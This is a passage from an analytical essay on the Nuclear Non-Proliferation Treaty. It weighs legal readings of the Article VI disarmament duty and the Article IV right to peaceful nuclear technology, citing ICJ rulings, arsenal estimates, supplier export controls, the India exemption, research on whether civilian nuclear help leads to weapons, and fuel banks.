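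It is harder to settle whether nuclear disarmament must wait for general disarmament. The preamble describes eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament, and presents easing international tension as a way to make this possible. Ford concludes that a state does not breach the NPT by keeping nuclear weapons until a general disarmament treaty exists, although nothing stops it from disarming sooner. But Article VI lists nuclear disarmament and the general treaty as separate subjects for negotiation, and another paragraph of the preamble declares an intention to take measures "in the direction of nuclear disarmament" without making them depend on general disarmament. The drafters probably expected states to give up their last warheads only when they gave up large conventional forces, which was the American position in 1962, but that does not mean talks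 on nuclear weapons could wait until then.

### The World Court's opinion of 1996

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the main answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

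The judges then took up disarmament, which the Assembly had not asked about. The International Court of Justice (1996) reasoned that lasting disagreement over the legality of such deadly weapons would damage international law, and that complete nuclear disarmament was the best way to end that disagreement. The judges held that Article VI went beyond "a mere obligation of conduct" and required the parties "to achieve a precise result". They called this a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". In the formal conclusions, all fourteen judges, including judges from all five nuclear-weapon states, agreed that an obligation exists to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to conclude those negotiations.

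The formal conclusion mentions neither Article VI nor the treaty's parties, so it can be read as a rule for every state. The reasoning gives this reading some support, since the judges observed that the General Assembly had repeatedly adopted unanimous resolutions on nuclear disarmament and that any realistic effort needed the co-operation of all states.

Ford questions the opinion's authority, pointing out that advisory opinions do not bind states. Ford also notes that the Court's vice-president, the American judge Stephen Schwebel, called the passage on Article VI a dictum, meaning a remark on a point the case had not raised. Ford suspects that the Court exceeded its powers, since it may advise only on questions put to it. But the judges placed the finding among their formal conclusions, and Schwebel voted for it. A law-journal appraisal, *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World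 Court*, describes the unanimous finding as apparent common ground between states with and without nuclear weapons. That goes too far, since judges do not represent their governments.

His logical objection is more serious. No single state can conclude a negotiation, so if one government offers fair terms and the other refuses, both seem to violate the Court's standard. A speaker in The Hague in July 2026 defended the Court by appealing to the principle of good faith, in remarks published by PNND, a network of parliamentarians working for disarmament. The speaker took good faith to mean working sincerely toward the objectives that the parties have agreed. The duty to conclude could then be a duty on each state not to cause talks to fail, which can be applied to one state at a time. But the judges did not explain it this way, and the words "precise result" suggest something stricter.

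Two other rulings support a middle position, in which a state need not reach agreement but must be open to changing its stance. In a 1931 opinion on a railway dispute between Lithuania and Poland, the Court's predecessor held that an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach agreement. In 1969, ruling on the division of the North Sea continental shelf, the Court said that negotiations must be meaningful, and that they are not if a party insists on its own position without considering any change.

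### How the readings fare under the rules of interpretation

Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, makes the fullest academic case for a demanding reading in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). He argues that the nuclear-weapon states have given non-proliferation an unwarranted priority over disarmament and civilian nuclear energy. According to Ford's critique of the book, *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011), Joyner also thinks the Court misread Article VI. In Ford's summary, Joyner instead reads the article as requiring states to "proactively, diligently, sincerely, and consistently pursue meaningful negotiations".

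The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969, contains the accepted rules for settling such disputes. An interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context, including the preamble, and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The parties' later agreements and practice also count. The interpreter can use the drafting record to confirm the result, or to determine the meaning when the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurdity.

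On ordinary meaning, Ford has the better case against a duty to conclude. But his test is stricter than his critics sometimes assume. He accepts that a state that makes no good-faith effort is in breach, and that observers must judge its seriousness from incomplete and often circumstantial evidence. A government that rejected every proposal for years and made none of its own would fail that test. Ford complains that Joyner's adverbs add no legal content, but the 1969 judgment supports the requirement that talks be "meaningful". Ford and Joyner disagree less about what the words mean than about whether the United States has complied with them.

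Joyner's argument is strongest on the treaty's object and purpose. He contends that the treaty has three equal purposes and that the negotiations produced a contract in which each side gave something in return for what it received. A review published by the Arms Control Association accused him of choosing his facts selectively, but accepted his account of how disarmament and peaceful use entered the text. Ford replies that a clause can be necessary for agreement without being central to the treaty. He says negotiators sometimes include empty language so that a party that lost an argument can retreat with some dignity. He also understands the "three pillars" to be a phrase American diplomats invented in the 1980s to draw attention away from disarmament. Neither argument settles what the treaty's purpose was, and a lawyer who starts from three equal purposes will read Article VI as more demanding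 than a lawyer who starts from non-proliferation.

The dispute over later agreements concerns thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament that the review conference of 2000 adopted by consensus. Joyner treats them as part of the standard for judging compliance. Ford answers that the conference did not claim to be interpreting the treaty and that many of the steps are too vague to assess. One, for example, calls for placing surplus fissile material under international control "as soon as practicable". He accepts that carrying out the steps is evidence of good faith, but denies that neglecting them proves a breach.

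The Vienna Convention leaves some room for Joyner's argument, because it covers later agreements on how parties apply a treaty as well as on what it means. But it only requires an interpreter to take such agreements into account. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that decisions by conferences of parties can amount to later agreements but often just offer a range of practical options, which describes the thirteen steps well. Ford adds that anyone who wanted to prevent consensus at future conferences could do so by spreading the word that their texts would be legally binding.

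The drafting record supports Ford more clearly. The negotiators rejected proposals to include a list of measures and a duty to reach agreement, and Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". According to Ford, Joyner's book never discusses this history. The rejections show that the nuclear powers did not promise particular measures or success, but not that their promise to negotiate was empty. William Foster, who led the US disarmament agency, said in 1968 that the treaty obliged the United States to pursue talks on further measures.

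*The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008) accepts that much of Ford's argument would hold if Article VI were a clause in a contract or an ordinary treaty, but holds that it should be read in mainly political terms, as part of the central bargain. This political reading explains why governments feel cheated, but not which acts would be unlawful. A legal chapter, *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, describes the exact scope of the obligation as uncertain. The rules of interpretation best support a duty on every party to make a sincere and continuing effort to negotiate, but not to guarantee success.

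According to Ford, Joyner concludes from this reading that the policies of the five nuclear-weapon states amount to a "material breach", which would allow other parties to suspend the treaty in their relations with those states. Ford thinks this would give everyone permission to build the bomb. That seems too strong even if the breach were real, since a state's promise under Article II is also owed to its non-nuclear neighbours, which have not breached the treaty.

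### Why the Marshall Islands' cases never reached the merits

The treaty has no court of its own and no clause sending disputes to one. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, nevertheless filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament.

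The Court can hear a case only if both states consent. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, with exceptions. The other six had not, and none of them agreed to take part. The Marshall Islands relied on Article VI in its case against Britain. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that they had the same duty under customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The Court's broad wording in 1996 had made that argument possible.

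On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The majority held that a dispute exists only if the respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its position. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a statement it had made in February 2014 at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, which Britain did not attend. The statement said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. The majority found this too general because it did not identify what any particular state had done wrong.

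The judges divided nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the British case they tied eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. Dissenting judges objected that the Court had been less formal in earlier cases, and that the parties' disagreement was plain by the time they argued in The Hague. The rulings neither confirmed nor withdrew what the Court had said about Article VI in 1996.

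A state could in principle have avoided the problem by sending a specific complaint before filing. In February 2017, however, Britain stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent and take part. The Marshall Islands' separate case against the United States in American federal courts also failed. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that American judges could not directly enforce Article VI.

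### One record, two verdicts

Without a ruling, governments argue from the record. The world's arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,300 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the yearly survey by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, estimates 12,187 for January 2026, a fall of about 83 per cent. SIPRI (2026) also gives estimates by country, in which "military stockpile" means warheads available for use and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

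| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Total, January 2025 | Total, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,177 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,459 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 600 | 620 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
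| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **World** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **12,241** | **12,187** |

The total number of warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. They seem to be doing so more slowly each year, and Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber dismantled ones. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year, but 91 of those are Russian and partly reflect a revised estimate. Outside Russia, the increase was 40, half of it in China.

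Ford defends the United States by pointing to how much it has reduced its nuclear arsenal. Ford (2014) reports in *Evaluating the NPT* that by 2010 the United States had cut its arsenal by 84 per cent from its 1967 peak. To show where the reductions started, his 2007 article describes an American war plan from the early 1960s that would probably have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. However, he credits the reductions to the end of the Cold War and not to the treaty. He is probably right, but this makes the reductions weaker evidence of compliance, because a state that disarms for its own reasons has not shown that it takes the duty to negotiate seriously. On the other hand, the United States and Russia made many of their deepest cuts under negotiated agreements, which Article VI clearly envisages.

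Critics look at what the five nuclear-weapon states are doing now. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits or reductions, and that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. Because the article sets no numerical target, defenders can point to the reductions since 1986 and critics to the lack of current negotiations, and both have their facts right.

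The modernisation of arsenals fits the critics' case better, though it does not settle the legal point. Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear-armed states are strengthening their forces. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Its new Sentinel missile will cost about 81 per cent more than first projected, and delays will keep the current Minuteman III in service until at least 2050. Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era strategic weapons, although its Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021 and no longer publishes the actual numbers. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that France has announced an expansion. Nothing in Article VI forbids a state to replace old weapons while it negotiates,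 but plans that run to mid-century make it harder to believe that a government expects negotiations to succeed.

China's growing arsenal complicates disarmament. SIPRI estimates that China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the US Department of Defense believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Its stockpile is still only about a seventh of Russia's, and Kristensen and Korda expect it to stay much smaller than the two largest. China can therefore argue that Russia and the United States should cut first, while the United States can argue that it should not accept limits that leave China free to build. Ford also warns that deep American cuts might lead allies who rely on US protection to seek nuclear weapons of their own.

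New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. According to Kimball, there are now no agreed limits on the two largest arsenals for the first time since 1972. The public has lost the official data that the treaty provided, so estimates such as SIPRI's have become less certain. Before the treaty expired, Russia offered to keep to its limits for another year, and the United States says it has proposed talks among several powers. Under Ford's reading, each government can claim to be pursuing negotiations and blame the other for the lack of them. Checking such a claim means judging whether the offers are sincere, and the NPT doesn't give anyone that task.

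The test ban is the measure for which non-nuclear states have pressed longest. It was on Mexico's list in 1967, and a comprehensive treaty opened for signature in 1996. That treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring system works anyway, and most governments treat testing as unacceptable. That norm is under strain. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American tests and, as Chatham House notes, the United States has accused both Russia and China of testing. Critics of the five nuclear-weapon states see the test ban as good evidence against them, because negotiations produced a treaty that three of the five have still not ratified.

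### The prohibition treaty

At the 2010 review conference, the five nuclear powers rejected calls to start negotiating a convention that would eliminate nuclear weapons under detailed rules. Some states then stopped waiting for them. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment. Campaigners began to favour a simpler treaty that would ban the weapons first and leave the details of dismantling them until later, because it did not need the nuclear-armed states' consent.

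In 2014 a group of non-nuclear states called the New Agenda Coalition presented this idea as one of the "effective measures" that Article VI requires. The supporters still based their legal case on the article, but they no longer expected the five to act on it. They argued that they could negotiate without the five because the article applies to "each of the Parties". On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained.

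The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, its parties may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow others to station them on their territory. They must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join, or join first and accept a plan with deadlines for destroying them under verification. Article VI contains no such deadlines. But the new treaty does not name the international body that would verify the destruction.

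NATO allies that host American nuclear bombs cannot join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons while keeping them, because it bans stationing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention stationing, and lawyers still disagree about whether it allows the practice. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds Articles I and II deeply ambiguous on the question and proposes using the disarmament duty in Article VI to challenge the legality of stationing.

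None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join. They said that a ban ignored the security conditions that make deterrence necessary, would not eliminate a single weapon and would do nothing about North Korea's programme. In 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states jointly said that the ban contradicted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and risked undermining it. Other critics objected that the ban does not require its parties to accept the wider inspections that the IAEA has offered since 1997.

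As critics object, the ban has not yet disarmed anyone. Supporters expect it to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons less acceptable, and no one can yet show whether it will. There is less evidence for the charge that the ban undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No state has left that treaty to join the ban, whose parties must keep at least their existing IAEA safeguards. At the ban's first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026, governments again described it as a complement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

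Membership of the prohibition treaty is growing slowly, from 73 parties in February 2025 to 75 by December 2026, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying. The December figures come from *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, which adds that 46 other countries attended the review conference as observers. The nuclear-armed states boycotted it. The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

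## The right to peaceful nuclear technology and the limits on supply

In return for renouncing the bomb, many non-nuclear states expected access to civilian nuclear technology as well as disarmament, and they have received much of that access. Six countries generated nuclear power in 1968, and 31 do now. According to Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, the IAEA's yearly spending on technical help rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 per cent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. Mark Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, concludes that there is little evidence of suppliers infringing anyone's rights. Many developing countries disagree. They complain mostly about enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can also make material for bombs, and about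 who decides which countries may buy them.

### A freedom and a promise

The first paragraph of Article IV treats the right to peaceful nuclear technology as one that states already had, as part of their control over their own economies. It begins "nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" that right. Developed countries valued the right as much as poorer ones did. Shaker cites an April 1967 speech in which Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told parliament that the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on unhindered use of nuclear energy.

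Under the paragraph, states must exercise the right "without discrimination" and in conformity with Articles I and II. Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality" but dropped the idea after Canada's delegate replied that "without discrimination" already meant that.

The second paragraph adds a promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear goods and knowledge, and a right to take part in it. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador, argued for this in 1967, saying that countries that gave up experiments they might otherwise have carried out should receive the scientific benefits of other countries' experiments. Nigeria thought a right to take part would mean little if nobody had to respond, so the superpowers added the promise to facilitate.

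American officials described this promise differently to different audiences. In May 1968 the US representative told the General Assembly that it committed the nuclear powers, and anyone else able to contribute, to act. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that parties would have to co-operate only as far as they were in a position to, and that what they got in return might matter. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, also reports Seaborg's remark that the "ransom" for the non-nuclear states' signatures had got somewhat out of control.

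Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the treaty, points out that only the first of Article IV's two paragraphs mentions Articles I and II. Some developing countries have concluded that non-proliferation concerns cannot limit the exchange of nuclear technology under the second. Suppliers answer that this reading contradicts the spirit of the treaty. Article III gives them a better argument, because it forbids nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. Ford's *NPT Article IV* (2005) goes further and derives a duty to control exports from Article I, which forbids helping other states get nuclear weapons. But Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states, so it does not cover suppliers such as Canada, Germany and Japan.

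Much of the dispute comes from treating a state's freedom to develop nuclear technology as a right to be supplied with it. A state may be free to build an enrichment plant even if no other state is obliged to sell it one. The legal case for the freedom is much stronger than the case for a right to supply.

### Whether the right covers enrichment

Iran makes the broadest claim. Its working paper for the 2026 review conference, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), argues that the right extends to every peaceful nuclear activity, including enrichment and reprocessing. It points out that the treaty does not distinguish "sensitive" technology from the rest. It also cites the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences, in which the parties agreed to respect each country's choices about nuclear energy and its fuel-cycle policies.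 The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, so it includes both disputed technologies.

The Non-Aligned Movement takes the same view of the right itself. Its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered at the review conference on 4 May, claims a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle for peaceful purposes" and asks the conference to reject any restriction on the exchange of equipment, materials or information for peaceful use.

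The American position has narrowed. Goodman reports that during the negotiations the United States told other governments that the treaty did not prohibit enriching uranium, or stockpiling the product, if inspectors had access. President Johnson's administration told the Senate the same in 1968. In 2005 Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, told the review conference that the treaty was "silent" on a right to the full fuel cycle and gave nobody a right to receive any particular technology. After leaving office, he argued in *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights* (2009) that the inalienable right applies to "nuclear energy" itself, which a country can have without making its own fuel.

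The drafting history partly supports each side. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law-journal article on the phrase "peaceful purposes", finds that the drafters knew about enrichment and reprocessing and deliberately did not mention them in the treaty. Several countries proposed amendments specifying a right to fuel-cycle technology or a duty to supply fuel, but none succeeded. Sokolski and Squassoni, two American critics of the spread of fuel-making, add that the negotiators never agreed on a right to make nuclear fuel. In their view, inspectors could monitor such plants but could not detect a diversion early enough to stop a bomb from being made.

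On the other side, the General Assembly resolution that commended the treaty in June 1968 contained a paragraph written partly to satisfy Italy. It affirmed that signatories "will be able to acquire source and special fissionable materials" and equipment for processing and producing nuclear material. The materials include enriched uranium and plutonium. Article III of the treaty regulates exports of such equipment to non-nuclear states, which suggests that those states may lawfully own it. Neither text names a supplier or obliges any country to sell.

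The failed amendments therefore show that nobody promised to provide the technology, but not that the treaty forbids it. A state needs no permission to do what its treaties don't forbid. Pandey (2026), an Indian analyst, similarly writes that the text neither recognises nor prohibits enrichment. Ford's distinction between energy and technology weakens the claim to an "inalienable" right to enrich, but it doesn't make enrichment unlawful.

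The right is harder to interpret when a state has broken its inspection agreement. Ford told the 2005 conference that nuclear activities must conform to Articles I and II "(as well as with Article III)", but Article IV does not mention Article III. The parties closed part of this gap in 1995, when they agreed by consensus to describe the right as exercised in conformity with Articles I, II and III. Goodman argues that safeguarded activity is presumed peaceful, but that a state loses this presumption if it diverts material or works in secret. Iran, whose undeclared work the IAEA confirmed in 2003, replies that "allegations of non-compliance" should never limit a party's rights.

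Ford offered several warning signs that a programme is not peaceful, among them hidden facilities, front companies, and plants that make far more sense for weapons than for electricity. Iran's critics apply the last one to its enrichment plants, since the country has a single working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies the fuel. Iranian officials answer that foreign suppliers have failed to deliver before. After the 1979 revolution, Iran received no enriched uranium from Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company in which it had bought a stake. That is a real reason to want a domestic plant, but a government that wanted the plant for something else would give the same reason, and the treaty has no test for telling the two apart.

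### Atoms for Peace and India's test

The promise in Article IV was older than the treaty. In 1946 an American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that atomic weapons and civilian nuclear energy required the same industry. The United States then proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, but the plan failed. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower instead suggested that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. The IAEA grew out of this proposal. Meanwhile the United States trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors, asking recipients to promise peaceful use.

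The Irish plan had not offered non-nuclear states help with peaceful nuclear technology. In *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us*, Sokolski stresses that the Irish thought these states should welcome inspection for their own safety, without receiving technology in return. Ireland's foreign minister warned that power reactors produced weapons-usable plutonium as a by-product and that governments owning them would find it harder to resist building weapons. Article IV nevertheless made sharing peaceful nuclear technology a treaty commitment.

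India took that step outside the treaty. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor called CIRUS. India had extracted the plutonium in a reprocessing plant it built itself. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied its heavy water, which slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. India had promised both governments that it would use their help for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked the reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its word. India had not violated the treaty, since it had never joined, but the test showed that a promise of peaceful use gave little protection when the parties had not defined the term.

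### Rules made by the suppliers

Exporters were already co-ordinating their controls through the Zangger Committee, which dates from 1971 and lists the equipment that triggers the safeguards required by Article III. After the Indian test, seven exporting states formed a second group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1977 they agreed on guidelines that went beyond the treaty. They worked outside the treaty partly because France, a major exporter, was not a party to it until 1992.

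The exporters were also worried about sales to countries other than India. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France had contracts to build reprocessing plants in Pakistan and South Korea. The guidelines asked suppliers to show restraint over such sales. In 1992 the group added controls on dual-use equipment, meaning goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and required importing non-nuclear states to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Under the treaty alone, a supplier could sell to a non-party if inspectors covered just the items sold, so states that had refused to join could import on easier terms than members. The inspection requirement removed this advantage.

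Many parties thought the guidelines changed a settled agreement. They had accepted inspection in exchange for access, and a small group of exporters, meeting privately, was adding conditions that no review conference had approved. In 1978 the General Assembly's special session on disarmament declared that non-proliferation measures should not jeopardise the full exercise of the right to nuclear energy. The Non-Aligned Movement still objects to "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". Iran calls such restrictions a gross violation of Article IV and argues that any state with a full safeguards agreement should be able to buy without limits.

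Suppliers have a good legal case for limiting exports. The United States made clear during the negotiations that "fullest possible exchange" would not override existing export laws or compel anyone to sell, and Ford reads the word "possible" as acknowledging limits. The treaty also requires one kind of export control. Goodman adds that most parties accept the guidelines as supporting the treaty, and that exporters trade more willingly when they expect buyers not to misuse the goods.

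The suppliers' political answer is weaker. They say they judge buyers by the risk of proliferation, but in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, the American political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found little sign of this in more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear co-operation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that governments mostly used these agreements to serve their political and strategic interests, such as strengthening friendly states, and that non-proliferation norms explained very little. The data don't cover the tighter practice of recent years, but for the period in which most of the resentment formed, the complaint that politics decided who got technology seems largely right.

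### The exemption for India

In 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the two countries would resume civilian nuclear trade. The suppliers' 1992 rule barred this trade because India had a weapons programme closed to inspectors. On 6 September 2008 the group, by then 45 governments, agreed by consensus to exempt India from the rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for stricter conditions.

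In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, keep its voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing, and not export enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. Supporters argued that partial inspection was better than none, since India was not going to disarm, and that a country with its energy needs should be able to build reactors. Critics answered that imported uranium for the civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs.

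The exemption mattered to non-nuclear parties because suppliers had told them for thirty years that access depended on good non-proliferation behaviour. It let India, whose test had caused the suppliers to organise, buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. In 1995 the parties had agreed that new supply arrangements should require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. India met neither condition. China has meanwhile kept building reactors in Pakistan, which has no exemption, arguing that the contracts predate China's membership of the suppliers' group.

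The Non-Aligned Movement now calls for a "total and complete prohibition, as stipulated in the Treaty" on nuclear transfers to non-parties whose facilities are not under IAEA safeguards. Article III, however, requires safeguards only on the material and equipment transferred, and the reactors India imports are under inspection. The exemption therefore broke a suppliers' rule and a 1995 undertaking, but probably not the treaty. It also made membership look less valuable, because a state that had built the bomb could now get one of the main benefits reserved for states that renounce it.

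### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

Both the restrictions and the complaints about them depend on whether civilian help makes nuclear weapons more likely. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that it does. In his data on co-operation agreements, states that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or providing a research reactor raised the likelihood, not just help with enrichment or reprocessing. He argues that help lowers the expected cost of a bomb and gives a government experts who can advise that one is feasible.

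In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own technical aid. According to Nicholas Miller's summary, they found that states that received the agency's help with the fuel cycle were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. This is awkward for the IAEA, which is meant both to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to guard against its military use. But the finding concerns only part of the agency's work. Many of its projects, such as those on cancer treatment or sterilising insect pests, bring a country no closer to producing nuclear material.

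Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a different conclusion about power stations. He compared states that were generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, with states that were not. Those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed. He accepts that reactors add to technical capacity but argues that two political effects offset this. A civilian programme attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, who are then more likely to notice a secret military one. It also ties a country to foreign fuel and equipment, so the country has more to lose from sanctions.

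These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. Many countries signed co-operation agreements or received IAEA help without building a power station. Fuhrmann would count them as recipients, while Miller would count them as states without an energy programme. Miller lists Brown and Kaplow's article among studies that found only a weak link between nuclear energy and weapons.

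The statistics also have limits that more data can't easily remove. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so any estimate of what makes a programme succeed rests on very few cases. Governments that already want a bomb have reason to ask for reactors and training, so the help could look like a cause when it is partly a result. Fuhrmann also found that suppliers favour friends, and an ally in a dangerous region may receive help and want weapons for the same reason.

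Specialists objected at once. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. Matthew Kroenig had written a book linking the spread of weapons to sensitive nuclear assistance, a much narrower category than all civilian co-operation. Matthew Bunn of Harvard, whose study Miller cites, judged civilian energy "by no means the driving force" behind proliferation. Fred McGoldrick found that most nuclear-armed states relied mainly on dedicated military programmes, illegal purchases and deliberate help from states that already had nuclear weapons.

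The case for restricting enrichment and reprocessing is therefore stronger than the case for restricting reactors. Kroenig's work and Brown and Kaplow's both suggest that the risk lies in the parts of the industry closest to bomb material. Miller's results, though reassuring about power stations, do not support Iran's demand that suppliers drop their controls, because he attributes the weak link between nuclear power and weapons largely to the inspections and pressure that worried governments imposed.

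### Fuel guarantees and limits on enrichment

Suppliers can try to make enrichment unnecessary for other countries. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested a version of this in August 1967, proposing that the nuclear powers regularly transfer agreed quantities of fissile material to the non-nuclear parties. Italy had little coal or oil, had nearly exhausted its sites for hydroelectric dams, and remembered its trouble getting German coal during the Second World War. Each transfer would also have been a small act of disarmament. Delegates praised the plan but never seriously examined it because they were busy drafting the treaty.

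In February 2004 President Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have full-scale working plants, and that states giving up these technologies have reliable access to reactor fuel at reasonable cost. Ford told the 2005 conference that more than 170 parties had already decided they did not need such plants, and that compliant states would face "no real or imagined discrimination". That claim was hard to defend because the plan would have drawn a permanent line among non-nuclear states, with Japan and Germany on one side and almost everyone else on the other. The plan failed to win consensus among suppliers (Carnegie Endowment 2017). In 2011 they settled for a list of criteria that a buyer must meet, including treaty membership and compliance with safeguards.

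The Obama administration tried to attach conditions to individual trade agreements instead. The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms in 2009, when it legally bound itself not to enrich or reprocess in return for American co-operation. It also obtained a clause that lets it reopen the agreement if Washington offers another Middle Eastern state better terms. Few other governments have been willing to accept such terms, and Saudi Arabia has long resisted renouncing enrichment.

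Fuel banks came with fewer conditions. Russia set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. The IAEA opened its own reserve in Kazakhstan and stocked it with 90 tonnes in 2019, about enough for the core of one large power reactor. Voluntary contributions of about $150 million paid for the IAEA's bank, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private group, with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett. A state can buy from this bank if a political dispute cuts off its normal supply and it can't find fuel on the market. The state must have a full safeguards agreement in good standing, but it doesn't have to renounce enrichment.

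No state is known to have drawn on the bank. Most countries with reactors can buy fuel commercially, so they have little need for the bank. The countries most afraid of being cut off for political reasons tend to be those whose safeguards record is in dispute, and they could be ineligible when they need help. The Non-Aligned Movement remains cautious. It wants any fuel-supply scheme to be non-discriminatory and any decision on multilateral fuel-cycle arrangements to be made by consensus.

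The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers (the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany) took another approach. Its formal name was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and it let Iran enrich, within limits, in return for relief from sanctions. These were the main ones:

| Subject | Limit on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | 15 years |
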